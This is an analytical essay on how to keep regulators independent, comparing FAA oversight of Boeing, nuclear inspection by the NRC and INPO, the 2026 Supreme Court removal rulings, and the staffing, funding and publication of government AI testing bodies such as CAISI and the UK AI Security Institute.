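The FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times in three years, when its policy required only 54 audits, according to DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). But inspectors tended to choose processes they already understood, and seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays. They kept no full record of what they had checked, although final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. They also didn't ask for Boeing's data on where 787 work had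 needed redoing, which would have shown them where to look.

### Returning certificates to Boeing

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. FAA officials tried to return this power in August 2023, but the door-plug accident stopped the attempt. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria for returning it and had based their case for the 787 on only three inspections.

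Boeing kept its wider delegated powers throughout. In 2022 the FAA renewed them for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to see improvements first, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In 2025 it renewed them for another three years, and that September it began a trial in which it and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that the two had produced comparable findings on production quality. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

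The trial was a sensible test, and much better than three inspections. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient than the FAA's, they should have found fewer faults in the weeks they did the checks. But they knew the FAA was comparing results, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. The trial also covered only the final check on aircraft of an approved design. Confirming that a factory has followed a design is much easier than judging whether a new system such as MCAS is safe.

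### Why regulators delegate

No agency could employ enough specialists to do all this work itself. The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing. Even if the FAA hired thousands more, the engineers who built a new system would still understand it best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2012, a joint government and industry report urged the FAA to delegate more so that it could manage its workload and keep up with new technology (DOT OIG, 2015).

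The FAA struggles to fill even its existing posts. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation's acting inspector general told Congress that a third of inspector positions were vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines, and that the FAA sometimes inspected virtually when an inspector would normally need to be there (Behm 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*).

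Defenders of delegation can also cite aviation's safety record. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before the Lion Air crash, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to the fall, and figures for US airlines exclude both MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated the planes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

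Regulators have to delegate some work, so how they delegate it matters. The FAA could go back to appointing representatives itself, talk to them without their managers present, and let only its own engineers review new systems. An AI oversight body that asked a developer's staff to run tests for it would need similar precautions.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, depends less on what companies tell it because it stations its own employees inside the plants. Each site usually has at least two resident inspectors. The plant's operator must give them an office and immediate access, and plant employees may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An inspector who is there every day can see how people work when they aren't preparing for a visit.

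Such an inspector may also become too friendly with the people at the plant. This has happened in aviation, where an inspector general's audit found that the FAA's oversight of American Airlines "lacked objectivity". According to AVweb's *Cosy FAA Inspector Let Infractions Slide*, the FAA sent a complaint about the airline from a pilots' union to the airline itself to answer. To reduce this danger, the NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. But this means inspectors have to leave when they know the plant best, and seven years is still long enough for them to become friends with the staff.

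Resident inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had allowed the owner to delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and the NRC's inspector general concluded that this was largely to spare the company the expense. Having inspectors at the plant gave the NRC a chance to learn about the danger but didn't make it willing to impose costs on the owner.

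### INPO's confidential peer reviews

The companies that run American reactors also inspect one another. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, its operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All companies that run American power reactors belong to it.

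About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and interviews them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the ratings, but it has disclosed them to chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The companies also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

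Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why the companies put up with this. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each had a strong interest in how safely its worst-run competitor operated.

Peer pressure had its limits, though. INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left. INPO had identified many of the problems, but the company's leaders could ignore its findings until the NRC closed the plant.

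### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors became more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often indicate that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the early 2000s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from less than 60% of capacity to about 90%.

It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this, because every operator joined, leaving no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, the companies gained experience, and some poor plants closed. From the late 1990s, competition in electricity markets also rewarded plants that ran without interruption. INPO probably helped, since it spread lessons between plants as nobody had before, and Peach Bottom suggests that it often knew where the problems were. But its reviewers failed to catch the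 corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### Candour, secrecy and public trust

INPO's defenders argue that secrecy makes its reviews more honest. They say plant managers speak more freely about near misses when their accounts won't appear in newspapers or lawsuits, and reviewers can criticise a company bluntly without alarming people who live near its plants. INPO shared some reports on safety incidents with the NRC on condition that they stay confidential. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued the NRC to get them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, partly because companies might stop volunteering information if the government released it.

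INPO's reports are confidential, so it may make a reactor safer without giving people who live nearby any reason to believe that it has. They have to rely on the NRC, which publishes its inspection findings and can close a plant. Secrecy is therefore much easier to accept in a body that supplements a public regulator than in one that replaces it. An AI body modeled on INPO, without a public regulator alongside it, might improve developers' conduct but would do little to settle public doubts.

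INPO would also be hard to copy because AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival could learn valuable trade secrets. In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without threatening its business. INPO also drew many of its early staff from the US Navy, which had trained its own reactor specialists. AI has no comparable source of experts who know the technology but are independent of the companies being inspected.

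### Pressure on the NRC since 2025

The NRC has become less independent of the White House since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their important rules for White House review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. E&E News reported the next month that a representative of Trump's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested.

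Wanting the NRC to move faster was reasonable. Politicians of both parties had complained for years that it took too long to license reactors, and in 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law telling it to work more efficiently. A fast approval may still be sound, but residents near a new reactor will find it harder to believe that the decision was about safety if the commissioners who made it had reason to fear for their jobs. INPO could also lose influence, because a company that no longer expects the NRC to shut a badly run plant has less reason to listen to its peers.

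## The 2026 Supreme Court ruling on firing agency heads in the United States

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down the for-cause protection that barred the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. President Trump disregarded the same kind of protection when he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Court's reasoning applies to nearly every federal regulator, so Congress probably can't create an AI regulator whose heads are protected from being fired by the president without cause.

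### What for-cause protection did

Congress first gave a commission this protection in 1887, when it created the railroad regulator that Richard Olney wrote about in his letter. It gave the FTC the same protection in 1914. The FTC had five members with seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party.

In 1926 the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and its opinion suggested that he could fire any executive official. Franklin Roosevelt probably thought he had this power when he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who had called the agency "an instrument of oppression". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive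 power, because it merely helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and helped the courts by judging cases.

Congress then set up dozens of agencies on the same pattern. Presidents could still fill vacancies, put pressure on budgets and usually choose the chair, and the FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next. But a president couldn't fire a commissioner for bringing an unwelcome case, and had to accept members of the other party who could object in public.

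The Court began to retreat from its 1935 ruling long before 2026. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC had exercised some executive power even in 1935. It struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and for the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021.

### The majority's argument

Trump's second term began with two Republicans and three Democrats on the FTC. He named a new chair, and the old one, a Democrat, resigned. In March 2025 he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't accuse either of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three.

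Chief Justice John Roberts's argument for the majority has four premises:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president.
2. The president can't enforce every law alone, so officers use this power on the president's behalf.
3. The president can be responsible for these officers only if free to fire them for any reason.
4. FTC commissioners use executive power.

It follows that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will.

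For the first two premises, Roberts relied on the founders' decision to have a single president rather than a council, partly so that voters would know whom to blame. For the third, he relied on a 1789 debate about the first government departments. Congress deleted a clause that let the president remove the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, because it might have implied that this power came from Congress rather than the Constitution. The fourth premise is the most secure. Roberts wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies, and in 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

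### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, mostly attacked the third premise. The only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Parliament had often limited the English king's power to dismiss officials, so the founders had no reason to think executive power included an unlimited right to fire people. Alexander Hamilton strongly favoured a single president, but wrote that the Senate would have to consent "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace". Sotomayor read the 1789 debate as settling only that the president could remove officials when Congress had said nothing about removal.

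The third premise does look weak. Voters can blame a president for appointing a bad commissioner, or for keeping one who neglects the job, even if the president can't fire a good one. But *Humphrey's Executor* was also hard to defend as written, and Sotomayor did not claim that today's FTC exercises no executive power.

Her argument about the consequences was stronger. Fixed terms and seats for both parties mean little if a president can fire every opponent and leave their seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans.

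The Court did not say whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants from being fired. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) predicts that the government will argue the president may remove them too. Job protection for staff matters a great deal for an AI body because changes to staff contracts did the most damage at Indonesia's KPK. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that the administration had already moved tens of thousands more federal posts into a category without the usual job protection.

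### Why Federal Reserve governors kept their protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage applications. By five votes to four, the justices held that the law entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They didn't decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing her.

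The Court also upheld the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history. The First Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and a second bank later had similar independence. The majority took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and treated the Federal Reserve as the banks' successor.

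Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the rulings. The Federal Reserve can seek fines of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power by the standard the Court applied to the FTC.

An AI regulator would have great difficulty qualifying for this exception, because the founders had nothing comparable. Congress could try giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve, but the Court left open how much executive power the central bank can hold while its governors are protected from being fired at will. The move might therefore endanger the independence of monetary policy without making AI oversight independent.

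### Binding power or insulation

Before the ruling, a common proposal was a federal AI commission that could license developers and whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" run a licensing system. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the ruling eliminates this option. A body that licenses or fines developers enforces federal law, so the president can probably fire its heads.

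A private body's board can keep its leaders even if the president wants them removed, but the body has no legal power over a company that hasn't agreed to obey it. If Congress gives it such power, courts will probably require a federal agency to supervise it, as the SEC supervises FINRA. A president could then try to control the private body through that agency.

But this control would be less direct than control over an agency head, who may get new instructions every day. Wilf-Townsend points out that a government might review a private auditor's licence only every few years, and that the law could require a formal process to end it early.

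### Ways around the ruling

Congress could create a body that only investigates and advises. The Court said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. Such a body could examine developers and publish its findings, much as the Government Accountability Office does with federal spending, but it couldn't fine anyone or stop a release. It would also be exposed to pressure from Congress. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now one of the dissenters, argued that agencies shielded from the president tend to fall further under Congress's control.

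An investigative role may not stop the president from firing an oversight body's heads if the body sits in the executive branch. Justice Sotomayor thought the ruling might reach even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

Congress could instead make it harder for a regulator's remaining members to act after the president fires the others. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum rules, which require a minimum number of members to be present, and supermajority votes. If an AI commission had five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needed four votes to act, the president's allies would need at least one vote from the other party. If the president fired both opposition members, the remaining three could not act.

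The wording matters because a rule requiring four-fifths of the members *in office* would let those three act alone. Even a well-drafted rule can't force a hostile president to keep the commission working. Paralysis would suit a developer that wanted no inspections, but if the law required the commission's approval before each release, paralysis would stop every developer from releasing new models.

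Senate confirmation gives senators some influence over who joins an agency, but none over who stays. They can refuse to confirm a loyalist, but that leaves the seat empty and may deprive the agency of a quorum. If the president's party controls the Senate, senators might confirm the loyalist anyway.

States can still protect their own regulators, because the ruling concerns the federal executive. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. But governors may pressure state agencies, developers could face many conflicting sets of rules, and Congress could override state laws.

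Finally, developers could sign a contract that binds them to a private body's decisions. They might each put down a large deposit and lose it if they released a model against the body's advice. But developers could refuse to sign, or leave when the contract expired. Competitors that agreed to delay their products might also face an antitrust case, and the president now controls both federal agencies that bring such cases.

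Gorsuch described how a president could use such powers together. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face a new FTC rule against one of its business practices, then a workplace safety case. A president who can't fire the head of a private AI body could still pressure its member companies.

Gorsuch also warned that powers given to an agency are hard to take back. Congress can grant them by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto their repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So legislators who are unsure how much power an AI agency needs have good reason to err on the side of granting too little at first.

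### Gadinis's argument against a federal AI agency

On 14 September 2026, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, took this as a warning about every plan for a federal AI regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wanted a version of FINRA that reported to a Treasury official. Under each plan, the president could fire the person in charge.

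Gadinis would keep both standard-setting and auditing outside government. A private board would write the standard, and outside auditors would verify compliance, as in accounting. The leading developers already publish safety frameworks, and Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of its AI since 2019, but in his view no one independent checks that developers follow their own procedures.

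But a standard based on what developers already do may require very little more of them. American accounting standards rely on the SEC for their force, so a similar arrangement for AI would still depend on officials the president can dismiss.

Another objection is that a private board is undemocratic, because the public doesn't elect its members and couldn't remove them if they set the acceptable risk of a catastrophe too high. Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, answers that private testers would only establish what a model can do, while elected officials would decide what risk to accept and whom to punish. Freedman is not neutral, since he runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private testers of this kind.

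The division makes sense, since voters don't need a say in whether a model can break into a power station's network. But testers make value judgements when they choose which dangers to look for and how much evidence is enough. Freedman would also have them report to CAISI, whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. An administration could ignore a finding it disliked, although doing so would be more embarrassing if the testers had already published it.

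### The case for presidential control

Supporters of the ruling make the same democratic objection to independent agencies. Roberts argued that when the president controls an agency, people know whom to blame for its mistakes "and whom to fire". He denied that for-cause protection had ever taken politics out of regulation. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) that presidential oversight will also produce better policy. The American Bar Association and others had called for independent agencies to go through the same White House review as other agencies.

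William Humphrey's career supports part of their case. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey owed his FTC post mainly to party loyalty and had close ties to timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection would have kept him in office unless a president could prove neglect or misconduct, and capture is hard to prove. Such protection makes it harder for a president to capture an agency, but it can also protect an official whom industry has captured.

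But elections are a poor check on individual cases. Americans choose a president every four years, on many issues at once, and would rarely learn that a regulator had dropped an investigation of one AI developer. The president may also have a stake in the outcome, because the government buys AI from the companies it would be regulating. Presidential control is easier to justify for deciding how much risk the country should accept than for deciding whether a particular company's model is dangerous.

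## The government bodies that now test or regulate AI models: CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. No statute sets out its duties or protects its director from being fired without cause. Britain's AI Security Institute also sits inside a government department and has no statute of its own. Both need the developer's consent to examine a model that isn't publicly available. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, so it can demand access, and the European Commission can fine a company that refuses.

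### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and rewrote its duties in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists these duties, which include serving as the industry's main contact in the federal government, signing voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and comparing American models with foreign ones. CAISI is also supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty conflicts with testing, because foreign regulators might act on an unfavourable report about an American model.

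Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may test models before and after release, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. With its normal safeguards, a model will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and testers can't determine from a refusal whether it could. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

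Developers would be unlikely to give such access to an office they distrusted, but they can also withdraw it. The public has no right to see the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

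In June OpenAI proposed that Congress make CAISI's tests compulsory before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would have depended on CAISI having enough staff to finish its tests on time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers on OpenAI's list, such as AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI wanted CAISI to work out the methods with the companies it would be measuring, so CAISI would have depended on developers even to decide what its tests should look for. The FAA similarly came to depend on Boeing's engineers to judge Boeing's designs.

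### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it instead picked Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) refers to reports that officials pushed Burns out after four days. A department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and gave no reason for the change.

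The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The timing and the lack of any other explanation make this one plausible, but no official has confirmed it on the record.

The government might also have had a legitimate reason. Burns had just left Anthropic and would have been in charge of testing both its models and its competitors'. Federal ethics rules generally keep new employees out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception, and a CAISI director who couldn't deal with Anthropic would have been unable to do a large part of the job. But Burns's last employer was publicly known, and the department could have considered this before choosing him.

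Fall left after three months. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but not the circumstances. An unnamed official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). If so, the department did not make this clear in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

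It had still not done so on 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. An acting director with another full-time job has less time and less standing to defend the office than someone appointed to lead it.

### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the responsibility for testing frontier models to other agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they set up the process, but the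 order doesn't name Commerce or NIST among those the director must consult about a particular model.

A developer may volunteer a covered model for government testing for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left his job as the White House's AI adviser in March, may have helped to shorten the period. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), media reports credited Sacks with persuading Trump to delay the order, and he dropped his opposition once the period was shorter.

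The order also leaves open what happens if testers find a serious problem on day 29. The developer could in principle release the model anyway, but it might not dare to, because the administration can punish a company in other ways and has published no criteria for doing so.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, added that CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

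The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These fears are reasonable. A detailed report on what a model can do would help a criminal choose between models, and a description of a flaw in its safeguards would show how to bypass them. Even a score alone could help a foreign intelligence service learn what American testers can detect.

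But these are reasons to leave out details, or to wait until the developer has fixed a fault. CAISI could still have published a short statement of which model it had tested, for which kinds of danger, for how long, and whether the developer had dealt with the problems. The reported instruction did not distinguish between withholding details, delaying publication and publishing nothing at all.

In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, objected to the degree of secrecy (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. His case was more about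 competition with China than the need to check on American companies.

CAISI had never published most of its work, which limited what the public lost. It had reported on DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and in 2024 it published joint findings with the UK institute on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are a small part of more than 40 evaluations. Readers can't lower their estimate of danger based on a report they haven't seen, however good the tests were. If a body publishes nothing about any model, the lack of a report on one model is no evidence that the model is safe or dangerous.

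### Closer to the White House

By October the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

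If that date is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. The instruction would then have come from the centre's management, so a rule against outside interference would not have prevented it.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement had begun informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. Critics of the move fear that the White House will tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. It did need influence. In June it tested two Anthropic models days before the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to them, but Transformer found little sign that the test results had affected the decision.

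The case that CAISI is weakly insulated doesn't depend on the administration's motives. The administration replaced a director within days, left the post without a permanent holder for months and redrew the reporting lines, and it never had to give a public reason to anyone who could overrule it. Even if it had the best intentions, its successor would inherit the same powers. No one has produced evidence that an official changed a test result, or that the White House stopped the reports to spare a developer embarrassment. The claim that Burns was removed over Anthropic is credible but remains an allegation.

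### What a law would change

On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An amended text published by the House Science Committee (2026) says the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to make CAISI a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business.

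Establishing CAISI by statute would make it harder to abolish, and the stability might help it recruit, but that would not by itself protect its director from being fired or its reports from being withheld. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date would have been more useful in June 2026, because officials could not have stopped all publication without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it. Congress could impose such a duty even though, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, it probably can't stop a president from firing the head of an agency that licenses or fines developers.

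### Paying and recruiting public testers

Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year from 2024 to 2026. With its share of a federal technology loan, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, according to IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have a larger budget. IFP assumed that a typical technical employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 with overheads included. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside contractors. IFP estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

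Obernolte thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. He offered one amendment to raise the bill's figure and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer's sources said a House rule limited the budget figure to $20 million.

More funding would not fully solve the pay problem. Experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times a senior official's salary, often partly in shares. Kratsios told the House science committee that this made recruiting testers especially hard, and suggested "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government temporarily (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Some people will accept a large pay cut to do this work. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models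 behave as intended, is CAISI's head of AI safety.

Tours of duty keep an office's knowledge current, but they also keep staff moving between government and industry. A tester on a two-year contract may well be testing a future employer's model. The research on American officials suggested that people have more reason to be strict when their work is public. If this is also true of AI testers, the administration also made CAISI's staff easier to influence when it stopped publication.

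The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press says its budget is about eight times as large, but leaves out CAISI's loan. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. IFP calculates that CAISI would have about $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

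The institute has also had more freedom over pay. It has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay for people who don't manage a large department. It has hired senior people from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These government connections help the institute to be heard in government, but they also make it hard to describe the institute as independent.

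In 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, including technical staff, lawyers, economists and administrators. EU pay scales leave little room to offer a particular researcher more money. The EU also normally hires only citizens of its member states, which rules out most of the people who have built frontier models in California and most of those in London.

All three bodies rely mainly on general rules against conflicts of interest. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters in which they have a financial stake. British civil servants must declare relevant interests and may need permission for their next job. EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid the move or attach conditions. These rules work well enough in a ministry where few people own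 shares in the companies they deal with. They are harder to apply to AI testing, because a former OpenAI engineer may own a large stake in the company, and shares in a private company are difficult to sell quickly. Excluding everyone in this position would rule out many of the best candidates. A testing body could instead hire them on condition that they sell within a set time and do not work on their old employer's models until then.

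### The UK institute's reliance on consent

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute publishes research papers, findings from its tests of some named models, and free software that anyone can use to run similar tests. In December 2025 it published a report on trends across the many models it had examined.

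Some of the UK AI Security Institute's work reaches the public through the developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the institute is good at its job, though CAISI may have passed on its findings privately or in classified form. Developers also have some choice over what the public learns from the institute's tests, because it can't compel a company to publish anything.

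The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In 2026 the US government asked developers including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models from the institute, according to press reports summarised in Coates's *UK best placed to lead on global AI safety rules*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported that the US government reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

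Washington's reasons are unclear from the reports. A government might not want even a close ally's officials to handle a model that can break into computer systems. It might also want leverage over that ally. The institute lost access to a leading model even though it had done nothing to annoy the developer.

Even if Britain had given the institute the usual forms of insulation, such as a fixed term for its director, a guaranteed budget and full control over publication, the American request would have been just as effective. A minister with a good relationship with Washington seems to have restored access, and an institute at arm's length from the government might have found it harder to get a minister to intervene. But a body that owes its access to ministers has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, and perhaps to avoid embarrassing the Americans as well.

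Around the same time, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that Britain was in the best position to advance AI safety standards because of the institute's expertise. The institute tests Microsoft's models, so Smith's praise is informed, but a company might also praise an inspector because it wants to keep that inspector. The institute's record of finding faults that developers had missed is better evidence of its expertise.

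### The EU AI Office's powers

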